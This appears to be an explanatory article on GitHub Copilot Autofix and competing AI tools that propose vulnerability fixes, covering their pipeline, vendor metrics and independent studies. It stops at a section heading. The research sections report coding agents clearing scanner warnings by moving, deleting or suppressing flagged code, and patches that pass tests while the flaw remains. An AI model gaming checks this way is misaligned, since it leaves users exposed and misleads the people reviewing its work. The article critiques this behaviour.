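# GitHub Copilot Autofix and Other Vendors' AI-Suggested Vulnerability Fixes

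## How Copilot Autofix turns a security alert into a proposed fix

Copilot Autofix is a feature of GitHub, the Microsoft-owned service where companies and volunteers store and develop software. When a security scanner finds a suspected flaw in a project's code, Autofix sends the code around the flaw to a large language model, which proposes an edit. A developer then decides whether to use it. GitHub released the feature to all its paying security customers in August 2024. It began a public preview of an "agentic" version in July 2026 and made that version generally available in October. In the agentic version, the model works through several steps and tests its own fix before a person sees it. Competing vendors of security tools sell similar features.

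A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker can use, for example to read other people's data. Static analysis searches source code for such flaws without running it. GitHub's static analysis engine, CodeQL, lets security specialists query code as if it were a database. They write a query that describes a kind of flaw, and CodeQL returns every place in the code that matches. GitHub shows each match to the developers as an alert, which gives the location of a suspected vulnerability, though some alerts are false alarms.

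Developers on GitHub usually propose changes through a pull request, a set of edits that others can review before someone merges it into the project's code. CodeQL can scan each pull request, so the author sees any alerts while the code is still fresh in mind. It can also scan code that the team merged years ago. Alerts in this older code form a backlog that vendors often call security debt.

Security alerts pile up because scanners find vulnerabilities automatically but developers have to fix them by hand. GitHub's August 2024 announcement, *Found means fixed*, attributed the backlog to a shortage of security expertise and time, and added that a developer can spend hours reading unfamiliar old code and trying out fixes. *What is an Application Card?*, GitHub's description of how its AI security features work and where they fail, says that developers often have little training in secure coding.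 GitHub has an interest in describing the problem this way because it sells the remedy, but a scanner that produces hundreds of alerts could easily outpace the team fixing them.

### One alert through the 2024 pipeline

Take a web shop in which customers look up their orders by e-mail address. One file reads the address from the web request. Another builds a query for the shop's database in SQL, the standard language for such queries:

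```python
# routes.py
email = request.args["email"]
orders = find_orders(email)

# db.py
def find_orders(email):
    cursor.execute("SELECT * FROM orders WHERE email = '" + email + "'")
    return cursor.fetchall()
```

The `execute` line inserts whatever the visitor typed directly into the database command. A visitor who types `' OR '1'='1` instead of an address closes the quotation mark early and adds a condition that is always true, so the shop returns every customer's orders. This attack is called SQL injection. GitHub's *Database query built from user-controlled sources*, the help text for one of CodeQL's SQL injection queries, also lists tampering with data and destroying it as risks.

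CodeQL finds the flaw by treating `request.args` as a source, where untrusted input enters the program, and the `execute` call as a sink, where such input can do harm. If data can travel from source to sink without being made safe, CodeQL raises an alert. The alert gives the sink's location and the data's route, called the flow path. Here the path starts at the web request, passes through the call to `find_orders` and ends in the query string.

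Most of what outsiders know about the next steps comes from GitHub's *Fixing security vulnerabilities with AI*, an engineering post from the time of the first beta. A program on GitHub's servers checks that Autofix supports the language and then assembles a prompt, the text that goes to the language model. The prompt contains:

- general help on this type of flaw, usually with an example and its repair, which GitHub takes from the CodeQL query's own help text;
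- the alert's message and location;
- short snippets of code from each point on the flow path, and from any other place the alert mentions;
- the opening lines of each file involved (about ten, by GitHub's later count), because a fix often needs a new import there;
- a strict format for the answer.

The prompt leaves out the rest of the project. Prompt length was limited in 2024, so GitHub wrote rules of thumb that keep the context a fix is likely to need and cut less relevant lines. GitHub also uses the prompt to forbid the model from editing anything it was not shown, because the model would have to guess at the contents of an unseen file and could make them up. As a result, the 2024 system could not make the right repair for the web shop if it involved a shared validation function in a third file or a new test.

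The model's answer has three parts: an explanation in plain language, the code edits, and a list of any new dependencies, meaning outside software packages that the fix relies on. For the web shop the edit would consist of a "before" block and an "after" block along these lines:

```python
# before
def find_orders(email):
    cursor.execute("SELECT * FROM orders WHERE email = '" + email + "'")

# after
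def find_orders(email):
    cursor.execute("SELECT * FROM orders WHERE email = ?", (email,))
```

The replacement is a parameterised query. The question mark holds a place in the command, and the program passes the address separately, so the database treats the visitor's text as a value to compare and never as part of the command. Someone who types `' OR '1'='1` now searches for a customer with that text as an address and finds nobody. GitHub recommends this repair in the CodeQL query's help text, so the model has the instructions before it generates a fix. SQL injection is an easy case because the repair is standard and often fits on one line, whereas GitHub acknowledges that the model may struggle with subtle logic flaws or with data that passes through many files.

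Before-and-after blocks gave the best results of the formats GitHub tried. The model copies a passage of code and rewrites it, and conventional software locates the passage in the file and computes the diff. A diff is the standard way to record an edit, and it lists the line where each change starts and the number of lines removed and added. When GitHub asked the models to write diffs themselves, they often got the line numbers wrong because they were poor at arithmetic, and they included too little surrounding code for software to work out the intended edit. GitHub also tried a fixed set of line-editing commands.

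The "before" block may differ from the real file in its indentation, semicolons or comments, so the software uses a fuzzy search to find the nearest match and correct small errors. It then parses the edited code to check for syntax errors, and checks whether each name refers to something that exists and whether the types of the values are compatible. If it finds an error it cannot repair, it flags the edit as partly or wholly incorrect.

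Autofix handles dependencies separately. The web shop's fix needs none, but fixing another flaw might require a library that cleans user input. The model only names the package. Software written for each programming language finds the project's configuration file, checks whether the package is already listed, and adds it if not. GitHub then confirms that the package exists in the public registry for that language and checks it for known vulnerabilities or malicious code. The model could find and edit the configuration file itself, but it would need to see the project's file list and the relevant files, which would take more calls and longer prompts.

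Those lookups can miss malicious packages. Language models sometimes invent package names, and GitHub warns that Autofix may suggest a fabricated dependency that an attacker has published under a likely-sounding name. Such a package exists, so it passes the existence test, and it also passes the second test if nobody has yet reported it as malicious.

The developer sees the explanation and a diff next to the alert in the pull request, and can commit the fix, edit it or dismiss it. For an alert in the backlog, the developer presses a "Generate fix" button and can then open a new pull request with the result. Autofix changes nothing until a person accepts the suggestion. Sometimes Autofix produces no suggestion. The model can fail on one attempt and succeed on another with the same alert and code, and Autofix does not attempt a fix when a very large file forces GitHub to cut the context short.

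As GitHub described the pipeline, it showed customers a fix without first rerunning CodeQL or the project's tests on it. GitHub did run both on its own test set of alerts from open-source projects to tune the system. A customer's developer learned whether the fix had closed the alert only from the next scan after committing the change.

### What the agentic version changes

An agent, in this sense, is a language model that works in a loop with tools. It can open files, edit them, run programs and use the results to choose its next step. GitHub already had a general-purpose one, the Copilot cloud agent, which takes on programming tasks and returns pull requests. Agentic autofix puts that agent to work on security alerts. After a developer assigns an alert to Copilot, the agent goes through a sequence that GitHub's *Agentic autofix for code scanning alerts in public preview* sets out:

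1. It explores relevant files across the codebase, including files that the alert does not mention.
2. It writes a fix.
3. It reruns CodeQL on the changed code to see whether the alert has gone.
4. If the alert is still there, it revises the fix and tries again.
5. It opens a draft pull request with a summary of the fix, the reason why the fix closes the alert, and the validation steps it took.

During the preview, GitHub said this usually took two to four minutes. A reviewer can request changes by commenting on the pull request, and the agent then works on them.

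In the web shop, the agent could look for other functions that build queries in the same unsafe way, or find and use a helper the team already has for safe queries. The 2024 system could detect such a helper only if it was on the flow path. Teams can also state their preferences in written instructions. Jiang (2026), in *Introducing Agentic Autofix for code and dependencies*, gives the example of directing the agent to an approved input-validation function. Jiang's post is about Azure DevOps, Microsoft's other platform for software teams, but the agent on GitHub also follows custom instructions.

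Since late September 2026, the agent can also draw on its own earlier fixes if the customer has turned on Copilot Memory (Smith, 2026, *GitHub's Security Autofix Agent Now Remembers What It Fixed*). The agent looks through stored notes before it starts on an alert and saves the pattern of its fix afterwards. Each note about a repository cites the code that supports it. Copilot checks the citation against the current branch before using the note, and deletes notes that go unused for 28 days. Copilot's code review can read the same notes, so it may catch the same mistake elsewhere before a developer merges it. Poor fix patterns could presumably spread through the shared notes too.

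The rerun of CodeQL is the largest technical gain over the 2024 pipeline. A clean result means only that CodeQL no longer finds a path from source to sink, and deleting the order lookup altogether would produce the same result. The project's tests and the reviewer are still needed to check that the shop works. GitHub mentions CodeQL when describing the validation step but does not promise that the agent runs those tests.

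Even the narrower assurance does not cover every alert. GitHub's *About autofix for code scanning* explains that the agent reruns the default "code-scanning" suite of queries. The web shop's alert is covered, since GitHub's *SQL query built from user-controlled sources* lists the Python SQL injection query in that suite. But some customers, quite possibly those who take scanning most seriously, choose the larger "security-extended" suite or write their own queries, perhaps for an in-house framework that CodeQL does not support. The agent will attempt fixes for alerts that only those queries raise, but it cannot confirm that the fixes close them.

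It is less clear whether the agent retests fixes for alerts from other companies' scanners. GitHub wrote in its preview announcement that the agent reruns "the original analysis", and stressed in a correction six days later that it accepts alerts from third-party tools. But the announcement's step-by-step list mentions only CodeQL, and GitHub says in its documentation that it doesn't guarantee the quality of fixes for third-party alerts. The documentation is more specific than the announcement, and a cautious team would assume that nothing has retested such a fix until its own scanner runs again.

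A similar problem arises with AI Scan, a newer GitHub scanner that uses a language model to look for flaws CodeQL can't detect. Agentic autofix is available for its findings too, according to GitHub's *AI Scan for repositories in public preview* (2026). Where both scanners cover a repository, AI Scan skips whatever CodeQL already reports. CodeQL therefore didn't report these flaws before the fix, so the absence of a CodeQL alert afterwards is no evidence that the fix worked. Merging the fix doesn't close the AI Scan alerts either, and the team has to start a new AI Scan to check them.

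### Release history, models and default settings

GitHub announced Copilot Autofix in November 2023 under the name "code scanning autofix", at first for JavaScript and TypeScript alerts in pull requests. On 20 March 2024 it opened a public beta to customers of GitHub Advanced Security, its paid security package. By then the feature also handled Java and Python, and covered more than 90% of alert types in the four languages, according to GitHub's March post *Found means fixed* (2024). GitHub's *Code scanning now suggests AI-powered autofixes for CodeQL alerts in pull request* (2024) reports that GitHub switched the feature on automatically in all these customers' private repositories. In July 2024 GitHub extended the beta to the backlog of existing alerts.

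GitHub made the feature generally available on 14 August 2024 and gave it its present name (*Copilot Autofix for CodeQL code scanning alerts is now generally available*, 2024). On 17 September, GitHub made it free for all public repositories (*Now available for free on all public repositories*, 2024). GitHub's *Copilot Autofix is available for more code scanning alerts* (2025) reports work on a group of alert types that made up 29% of all CodeQL alerts. Suggestions for that group rose by 270%, and the overall number of alerts with an available fix rose by 8%. By August 2026, Autofix supported some of the queries for C#, C and C++, Go, Java and Kotlin, Swift, JavaScript and TypeScript, Python, Ruby, and Rust.

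Agentic autofix entered public preview on 10 July 2026. According to GitHub's changelog, it became generally available on 15 October 2026, the same day GitHub published *AI Scan for pull requests generally available* (2026). Six days later, Jiang announced that the Azure DevOps edition of Autofix, in limited preview since June, was moving to the agent as well. That edition can also propose fixes for vulnerable dependencies.

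The model behind Copilot Autofix has changed several times. In August 2024, GitHub said it was OpenAI's GPT-4o. By April 2026 it was GPT-5.1, according to GitHub's *About Copilot Autofix for code scanning*, and by July it was GPT-5.3-Codex, the newest model known to be named for Autofix in GitHub's documentation. As of August 2026, the application card names no model and refers readers to Copilot's general model list. Results from 2024 therefore come from an older model as well as a simpler procedure.

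The agent has not replaced the original feature, and the two have different conditions of use. *Agentic autofix GitHub* (Blanco, 2026) summarises the conditions for the October release, and GitHub's documentation from July and August 2026 gives those for the original.

| | Copilot Autofix | Agentic autofix |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts it takes | CodeQL alerts, in pull requests and on the default branch (the project's main line of code) | Code scanning alerts on the default branch only |
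| Result | One suggested fix per alert | A draft pull request, for up to 25 alerts together |
| Who can use it | All public repositories; private ones whose organisation has a Code Security licence | Code Security and Advanced Security customers on GitHub Enterprise Cloud |
| Default setting | On wherever CodeQL runs; administrators can turn it off | Off until an enterprise administrator allows it and an organisation or repository administrator turns it on |
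| Charge | No separate usage charge | AI credits, GitHub's unit for metered AI use, plus computing time on GitHub Actions |

A developer who opens a pull request with a new SQL injection flaw will therefore still get the original feature's single suggestion, even at a company that pays for the agent. GitHub withholds suggestions that fail its internal testing. Companies have less choice about how to fix backlog alerts than the table implies. Blanco points out that once a company turns the agent on, the paid "Assign to Copilot" button replaces the free "Generate fix" button. Blanco also has doubts about using the full allowance of 25 alerts, since a pull request that mixes so many fixes is harder to review than one with three.

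## What vendors claim about accepted fixes and time saved

GitHub has published performance figures for Autofix since March 2024, almost all of them about the original, single-suggestion feature. For the agentic version, GitHub has published the typical time to generate a fix, but apparently not how many of the resulting pull requests customers merge.

GitHub does not appear to have published an acceptance rate (the share of suggested fixes that developers commit or merge) for the original feature either. It should have the data, because in its engineering post on the first beta, GitHub said it collects usage statistics, including the share of suggestions that developers commit unchanged and the share they dismiss. It also tracks the fix rate, which is the share of alerts that a code change eventually closes, whoever wrote the change. The figures it has released cover test results, speed,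 backlogs and hours saved.

### The two-thirds claim and GitHub's test set

When the public beta opened in March 2024, GitHub said that Autofix helps developers fix more than two-thirds of supported alerts "with little or no editing". This figure excludes alert types that Autofix can't handle. GitHub did not say how many alerts it had examined, whose code they came from, or what it counted as "little" editing. It also did not say that customers had committed these fixes, so the figure is not an acceptance rate.

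It may well come from GitHub's own test set, since GitHub uses that set to judge how much editing a suggestion would need. For the first version, GitHub collected more than 1,400 JavaScript and TypeScript alerts, which 63 CodeQL queries had raised in open-source projects. It chose only alerts in code that the project's own tests exercise. An automated process then committed each suggested fix to a copy of the project and ran both CodeQL and the tests. GitHub counted a fix as successful only if it met four criteria:

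- The original CodeQL alert disappears.
- No new CodeQL alerts appear.
- The fix produces no syntax errors.
- The results of the project's tests stay the same.

The fourth criterion rules out a "fix" like deleting the web shop's order lookup, as long as some test covers that lookup.

GitHub reported that it had tripled its success rate on this set while using a sixth of the computing. It gave neither the starting rate nor the final one, so the improvement could have been from 10% to 30% or from 30% to 90%. The set has since grown to more than 2,300 alerts, and GitHub still merges every suggestion unedited and applies the same four checks. Staff also inspect many of the successes by hand. GitHub reports that "many" suggestions could be merged as they are and that many of the failures needed only small changes, but it gives no percentage.

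These criteria are sensible, and a pass rate would be useful, though it would probably overstate somewhat how well the product works. Code with good tests may be tidier than the average company's code, and these public projects may have been in the models' training data.

### The 2024 speed figures

GitHub's best-known numbers come from customer data for May to July 2024. GitHub looked at new alerts that CodeQL had raised in pull requests, in repositories with Advanced Security turned on, and measured the time from detection to a successful fix. It published these medians:

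| Type of alert | Developer committed the Autofix suggestion | Developer fixed the alert manually | GitHub's headline |
|---|---|---|---|
| All types | 28 minutes | 1.5 hours | 3x faster |
| Cross-site scripting (an attacker's script runs in another visitor's browser) | 22 minutes | Almost 3 hours | 7x faster |
| SQL injection | 18 minutes | 3.7 hours | 12x faster |

GitHub did not disclose the number of alerts, developers or customers behind these figures. In September 2025, its product page, *Application security where found means fixed*, still included the 28-minute figure and the threefold speed-up.

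The vendors' figures measure remediation time, which is elapsed time, including waiting. Suppose an alert appears at five in the afternoon, and the developer goes home and spends ten minutes fixing it at nine the next morning. The remediation time is 16 hours and 10 minutes. A one-click suggestion might persuade the developer to deal with the alert before leaving, which would cut remediation time by about 16 hours but save at most ten minutes of work. Closing the alert that evening might not protect anyone sooner, either, because the flawed code is still in a pull request and has not reached customers.

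Selection is a bigger problem. Developers choose which suggestions to commit, and they are more likely to commit a simple fix that they can check at a glance. A constructed example with ten alerts shows how much this could matter, even if Autofix saves no time at all. Six alerts are easy and take 25 minutes each, and four are hard and take 3 hours each, with or without a suggestion. Developers commit suggestions for five of the easy alerts and fix the sixth and the four hard ones by hand.

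The median time is 25 minutes for the committed suggestions but 3 hours for the manual fixes, because four of the five alerts fixed manually were hard. Autofix now looks seven times faster, although the team spent 14.5 hours on the ten alerts, the same as it would have spent without Autofix.

GitHub's wording seems to rule this out, since it compares the 28 minutes with the time "to resolve the same alerts manually". But a developer who has committed a fix doesn't then fix the same alert again by hand, so GitHub presumably means similar alerts. It has not explained how it matched them, whether by type, programming language, severity or something else. In a changelog entry published the same day, GitHub (2024) described the threefold gap differently, as applying to vulnerabilities "with a fix suggestion". That group would include alerts where the developer ignored the suggestion and wrote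 something else.

Comparing alerts that have a suggestion with alerts that don't would remove the effect of the developer's choice, but the alerts without one are probably harder, since they include those the model couldn't fix. The two groups also differ in the types of alerts they contain. In early 2025 GitHub looked for common alert types that were not getting suggestions and improved Autofix for those types.

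The rows for single types of flaw are some evidence against the simplest selection explanation, that Autofix looked fast only because developers used it on the easier types. If that were true, the gap should shrink when the comparison stays within one type, but it is larger for the two types that GitHub published. However, GitHub chose which two types to show, and alerts of one type also vary in difficulty. A SQL injection can sit on a single line or involve a query that the program assembles across five files, so the ten alerts in the example could all be SQL injections and still differ in difficulty.

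GitHub could measure how much Autofix speeds up fixes by withholding suggestions from a random sample of alerts and comparing them with the rest, but it has not reported doing so. Without such a test, it is reasonable to believe that Autofix speeds up routine fixes, but not to treat the multiples of 3, 7 and 12 as estimates of the speedup.

Customer testimonials from the same period are weaker evidence still. IT Brew's *GitHub debuts new software fixit tool, Autofix* (2024) quotes a GitHub-supplied testimonial from Kevin Cooper, a principal engineer at the health services company Optum. Cooper reported a 60% cut in time spent on security-related code reviews and a 25% rise in overall development productivity. The productivity figure is high for a tool that developers use only when a scanner has found something.

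### Security campaigns and the backlog

GitHub's *Security campaigns are now generally available to help address security debt* (8 April 2025) announced the release of a feature for working through old alerts. In a security campaign, a security team picks a batch of these alerts and asks developers to fix them by a set date. Autofix generates suggestions for up to 1,000 alerts at a time.

In a sample of early customers, GitHub found that developers fixed 55% of the alerts in campaigns, compared with around 10% of the backlog outside them. The 55% counts all fixes, including those developers wrote themselves. GitHub did not say how many customers it sampled or over what period.

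Several things besides Autofix change when an alert enters a campaign. The security team has already decided that the alert matters. The developers responsible get a notification and a deadline, and a named manager follows progress and helps them. Security managers can also have GitHub open a tracking issue in each repository. GitHub attributes the higher fix rate to this prioritisation, and reports that alerts in campaigns get about twice as much attention from developers.

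The two groups of alerts probably also differed from the start. A security team has little reason to put an alert in a campaign if it has already decided to live with the risk, so those alerts stay in the other 90%. The gap is so wide that campaigns very likely do get more old alerts fixed. To find out how much of the gap is due to AI, GitHub would have to run some campaigns with Autofix turned off.

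A newer backlog figure has the same gap. Zorz (2026), in *GitHub Agentic Autofix*, interviewed Marcelo Oliveira, GitHub's vice-president of product management, for the news site Help Net Security. Oliveira said that GitHub had seen a backlog fix rate four times higher than "human-only baselines". He attributed this rate to the previous version of Autofix, which only made suggestions, and not to the agent that the interview is about. The interview gives no sample, period or baseline rate. If the baseline was the 10% from 2025, the new rate would be 40%, lower than the rate GitHub reported for campaigns. It is also unclear whether the human-only teams had campaigns.

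On the agent itself, Oliveira went further than GitHub's documentation and said that it also reruns the project's tests.

### GitHub's totals for 2025

GitHub has reported that Autofix fixed more than 460,000 security alerts in 2025, with an average time to resolution of 0.66 hours (about 40 minutes), compared with 1.29 hours (about 77 minutes) without Autofix. That is roughly twice as fast, while the 2024 claim was three times as fast. The two results aren't strictly comparable because the 2024 figures are medians, and "on average" usually means the mean, which a few very slow alerts can raise a good deal. GitHub again does not say whether the faster group includes only alerts whose suggested fix was committed or all alerts that had a suggestion.

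Oliveira also told Zorz in the interview that Autofix saved developers more than 1.5 million hours of security review time in the same year. This is hard to reconcile with GitHub's other numbers. The difference between 1.29 and 0.66 hours is 0.63 hours, which comes to about 290,000 hours across 460,000 alerts. Even if Autofix had cut the time per alert from 1.29 hours to zero, it would have saved about 593,000 hours. Saving 1.5 million hours would require saving more than three hours per alert.

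GitHub may have a calculation that produces the figure of 1.5 million hours. Old alerts in unfamiliar code can take hours to fix, and the averages might cover only alerts in new pull requests. Several people might work on one alert, or GitHub might have multiplied the number of fixes by an assumed number of hours per fix. It has not published its method, and without a published method the figure is not a sound basis for a business case.

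### How the customer dashboard counts a fix

Paying customers can see figures for their own code on GitHub's security overview dashboard. GitHub's *CodeQL pull request alert metrics* defines the figures for pull requests. The closest to an acceptance rate is the number of alerts fixed with an accepted Autofix suggestion, as a fraction of all available suggestions. Since February 2025, GitHub has provided a similar figure for the backlog, which compares the number of fixed alerts with the total number of suggestions (GitHub, *It is easier to track your progress*, 2025).

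The dashboard's other comparisons are defined more loosely. They compare the remediation rate and mean time to remediate for alerts with an available suggestion against the same figures for alerts without one. A developer who ignores a poor suggestion and quickly writes a better fix therefore improves the results for the group with suggestions. The pull request figures also cover only merged pull requests, so they exclude abandoned work.

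GitHub's *Security overview dashboard metrics* defines mean time to remediate on the main overview page as the average time from the date an alert appeared to the date it closed, including nights, weekends and holidays. The average includes alerts dismissed without a fix, unless they were dismissed as false positives. A company could therefore lower its average by promptly dismissing every new alert as an accepted risk.

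When GitHub added a time-to-remediate chart for pull requests, its screenshot of the chart showed alerts closing in 15.6 hours with Autofix and 17.4 hours without it. The numbers may be sample data. If they are real, alerts with Autofix took about 10% less time to close in that organisation, far less than a threefold difference.

In December 2025 GitHub refined its calculation of "how much of an autofix suggestion was used" to fix an alert, so the dashboard evidently counts some suggestions that developers edited after accepting them. GitHub has not said how much of a suggestion must remain for the fix to count. A customer can't tell whether a fix would count if the developer kept one line of the suggestion and rewrote the other four. GitHub applied the new calculation to past data too, for both pull requests and the backlog, over about ten days. It warned customers to expect changes but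 didn't say in which direction.

This was one of several recounts. A year earlier, GitHub's *Enhanced CodeQL pull request alerts report* (2024) had announced a retroactive change that put more Autofix fixes on the dashboard. In June 2025, GitHub (2025) changed the pull request metrics again, but only for data from that day on. The latest known change came in March 2026. GitHub's *CodeQL pull requests insights on security overview now cover all protected branches* (2026) reports that the pull request figures, which had covered only the default branch, now include every branch that a team protects with rules about changes, and that past totals may rise as a result.

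Each change may have made the dashboard more accurate, but the changes also make old screenshots unreliable for comparison. If a company has a 2024 screenshot showing 200 Autofix fixes and a 2026 screenshot showing 400, it can't conclude that its developers use Autofix twice as much. It would need to look up both years again on the same day, and even then the June 2025 change might make the two counts not comparable.

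When Zorz asked which metric to trust, Oliveira would look at whether the code carries less high-risk exposure over time, and did not defend mean time to remediate. None of GitHub's published Autofix figures measures that change in exposure.

### Pixee's merge rate

Pixee, one of GitHub's competitors, does advertise an acceptance rate. Its service takes alerts from other companies' scanners, including those of Snyk, Semgrep and Veracode, filters out the false alarms and opens pull requests to fix the rest. Developers review each pull request before merging it. Pixee reports that customers merge 76% of its pull requests, based on more than 100,000 pull requests at large companies.

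Pixee's 76% merge rate is more useful than a speed-up figure, because each merge is somebody's decision about a particular fix. But it covers more than AI-written vulnerability fixes. The 100,000 pull requests include dependency updates, which often just change a version number. Pixee also writes many of its code fixes with more than 120 fixed rewriting rules that don't use a language model. It doesn't break the 76% down, so the rate for model-written fixes could be quite a bit lower.

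Pixee's 76% merge rate counts only fixes that become pull requests. Before attempting a fix, Pixee removes alerts it judges to be false alarms. A second language model then scores each AI-generated fix for safety, effectiveness and cleanliness, and sends weak ones back for up to five more tries. Fixes that never pass don't become pull requests. This filtering is probably good for customers, who have fewer bad fixes to read, but Pixee could be fixing far less than 76% of the alerts it receives.

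Pixee also says in one place that three out of four fixes merge on first review, and in another that they ship "without rework". Both claims are stronger than a 76% merge rate, which could include pull requests that developers corrected before merging.

Pixee compares its 76% merge rate with an estimate that customers merge fewer than 20% of Copilot's security fixes. The estimate comes from one unnamed security chief at a financial institution, who said that fixes took seven rounds of revision. Pixee uses it to claim that each resolved vulnerability costs about $39 with Pixee and more than $180 with Copilot. The comparison rests on little evidence and is also out of date, because Pixee describes Autofix as running on GPT-4o, which GitHub had replaced by April 2026. Pixee's complaint that GitHub has published no merge rate of its own is better supported.

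## Independent evidence on whether AI-written fixes work and get merged

Nobody outside GitHub appears to have published a test of Copilot Autofix. The closest evidence comes from researchers who gave security flaws to other models and agents, most of them older than the models GitHub uses now, and from counts of what open-source maintainers merged. Two papers tested other GitHub products. *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026) tested Copilot code review, which comments on pull requests, on violations of coding rules. *Security Weaknesses of Copilot-Generated Code in GitHub Projects* (2023) tested whether Copilot Chat could repair insecure code that Copilot had written.

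### A closed alert is not always a removed vulnerability

Suppose the web shop sends customers back to the page they came from after they log in. The address of that page arrives in the web request, so an attacker can send out a link that starts at the real shop and ends at a fake one. A scanner reports the flaw, and a model proposes this fix:

```python
# before
return redirect(next_url)

# after
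if next_url.startswith("https://example.com"):
    return redirect(next_url)
return redirect("/")
```

The new check rejects `https://attacker.test`. It still accepts `https://example.com.attacker.test`, which starts with `https://example.com` but belongs to the owner of `attacker.test`. A sound fix would extract the host name from the address and require it to be exactly `example.com`.

A scanner misses the mistake if its query treats any comparison with a fixed prefix as making the address safe, because the path from source to sink stops at the check and the alert closes. Some scanners have a separate rule for incomplete address checks, which could catch this one. The project's tests miss the mistake if they include only a genuine page and an obviously foreign address. If both the scanner and the tests miss it, the fix would meet all four of GitHub's criteria for success on its test set.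 The agentic version would not catch the mistake by rerunning the analysis either, because the same query would give the same result.

Researchers therefore prefer a proof-of-vulnerability test, which carries out an attack and passes only if the attack fails. But such a test covers only the attacks its writer thought to include. For example, the fix above would pass a test that tried only `https://attacker.test`.

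*Evaluating LLMs for One-Shot Patching of Real and Artificial Vulnerabilities* (Garg and Degiovanni, 2025) gives a similar example from real Java code. The developers' fix checked the finished web path for `..`, which attackers use to reach restricted directories. An artificial variant checks the name of a parameter instead, which leaves the code looking guarded but still open to the attack.

People also close alerts without fixing the flaw. In *PredicateFix*, Xiao, Zhou and colleagues (2025) collected about 130 commits in which developers had made a CodeQL alert disappear, and excluded 13 because the change was irrelevant to the flaw. Some had only moved to a programming interface that CodeQL doesn't cover. *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026) found that some changes by coding agents also reduced the number of warnings by moving, deleting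 or suppressing the flagged code.

### How often model-written patches are correct

Xiao and colleagues' experiment on the remaining 117 vulnerabilities most closely resembles Autofix, because it also starts from CodeQL alerts. They gave each model the alert's name and description with 20 lines of the surrounding code, applied the suggested fix and reran CodeQL. They then read the patches that closed an alert and rejected any that removed or broke existing functions.

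One of the six models tested was the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, and GitHub named GPT-4o as Autofix's model that same month. GPT-4o closed 70 of the 117 alerts (60%), but only 59 of those patches (50% of all alerts) passed inspection. About one in six of the patches that closed an alert damaged the program. More of the patches could be bad, since the researchers did not try attacking the patched programs and could have accepted a fix like the `startswith` check.

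GitHub's prompt contains more than this one did, including the help text of the CodeQL query. Xiao and colleagues tried adding that text and several other kinds of material. Results varied by model, with small gains in some cases and losses in others. When fixing a flaw in the Apache Cassandra database, GPT-4o followed the help text and chose a setting that works only in Java 10 and later, although the project also had to run on Java 8.

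Examples of safe code helped far more. A CodeQL query contains conditions that describe safe code. PredicateFix, the researchers' own tool, finds which condition the vulnerable code fails to meet, searches other projects for code that meets it, and adds that code to the prompt. With these examples, GPT-4o closed 92 alerts, 75 of them correctly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also from 2024, did best, with 81 correct repairs.

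Part of the gain may come from extra attempts. PredicateFix tries another example whenever CodeQL still reports the alert, while the plain prompt got one try. The agentic version of Autofix also rescans repeatedly. PredicateFix closed many more alerts than the plain prompt, but the alerts it closed were no more likely to be fixed correctly. Across the six models, bad patches made up 15% of closed alerts with PredicateFix and 14% with the plain prompt.

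Al-Maamari (2026), in *Why LLMs Fail*, reports much worse results under a stricter test. The study used 64 flaws from Vul4J, a public collection of Java vulnerabilities that come with proof-of-vulnerability tests. The model made five attempts at each flaw, with only the vulnerable code and the name of the flaw type to go on. The paper names the model as Gemini 2.0 Flash in one place and Gemini 3.0 Flash in another; both are fast, cheap models, and Google released even the newer one in 2025. The 319 usable patches turned out as follows:

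| Outcome | Patches | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw removed and all tests pass | 79 | 24.8% |
| Flaw remains and other tests fail | 164 | 51.4% |
| Code does not compile | 42 | 13.2% |
| All functional tests pass but the flaw remains | 33 | 10.3% |
| Flaw removed but other tests fail | 1 | 0.3% |

The 33 patches that work but stay insecure are the dangerous ones, because they would pass continuous integration tests. A team that relied on those tests alone would have accepted 112 patches, 29% of which would have left the flaw open. The 51.4% figure looks worse than it is, because a patch could land in this group by failing very few tests. The median patch passed 99.9% as many tests as the human repair did.

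Results varied a lot by type of flaw. The model fixed 45% of infinite loops, 17% of cross-site scripting flaws and none of the input validation flaws. For permission flaws, 35% of patches passed the functional tests but remained insecure. These percentages are rough because each is based on only four to eight vulnerabilities. The model had more trouble with flaws that had required larger patches from developers, but the length and complexity of the code made no clear difference.

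The data don't support Al-Maamari's further argument that refining a failed patch is unlikely to help. He bases it on only one of the 319 being a near miss, but the scoring gives a patch no credit for security unless it defeats the attack, so a nearly secure patch would almost never count as a near miss. The model also wasn't given feedback and a second chance.

An agent that does get feedback can score very differently. *CodeCureAgent* (2025) describes one whose changes must each pass a build, a rescan and the project's tests. It produced passing fixes for 96.8% of 1,000 static analysis warnings, compared with 67.6% for CORE, an earlier tool based on a language model. But researchers call such fixes only "plausible", and the faulty address check would also count as plausible.

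It is hard to say whether Autofix would do better or worse than the models in these experiments. Al-Maamari's prompt left out the flow path and repair advice that GitHub supplies, and newer models should be stronger. But tests on public collections of old flaws may overstate the ability of a model that saw the published repairs in training. Garg and Degiovanni tested 14 models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, on 15 real Vul4J flaws and 41 artificial variants of them. The models did better on the real flaws, as one would expect if they partly remembered the repairs. As a baseline for low scores, Garg and Degiovanni cite earlier work in which repair tools without language models fully repaired fewer than 10% of real vulnerabilities.

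### New vulnerabilities in AI-written patches

A patch can also introduce a new flaw. Sajadi, Damevski and Chatterjee (2025) looked for such flaws using SWE-bench, which contains more than 20,000 issues from Python projects on GitHub, each paired with the code change that resolved it. The issues are mostly ordinary bugs, not security alerts. The researchers asked Llama 3.3, a Meta model from 2024, to resolve the same issues, then ran CodeQL and two other scanners on the code before and after each patch. They counted a new vulnerability only if at least two scanners flagged the same file and an author confirmed the finding by hand.

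Llama's patches added 135 vulnerabilities and the developers' patches added 12, a ratio of about 11 to 1. (Al-Maamari and others cite an older figure of nine to one.) The gap was much smaller for GPT-5.4 nano, a newer but small OpenAI model, which added 3 vulnerabilities on a subset of 2,294 issues where developers added 2. The researchers also examined published patches from four agents, at least three of which ran on Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The worst, OpenHands, added 44 vulnerabilities on that subset, 35 of them in three issues.

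The comparison favours the developers, because their patches had been merged, while nobody had reviewed the models' patches. Llama also had to write whole files, which gives a model more chances to make unnecessary changes. Even so, it added fewer than one vulnerability per 150 issues. The rate for Autofix is probably lower still. Sajadi and colleagues found that vulnerable patches tended to span more files, and that most of Llama's came from bug reports that lacked a code example, the expected behaviour or the steps to reproduce the problem. A CodeQL alert is far more specific than those reports, and the original Autofix usually makes a small edit.

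### A small trial with human participants

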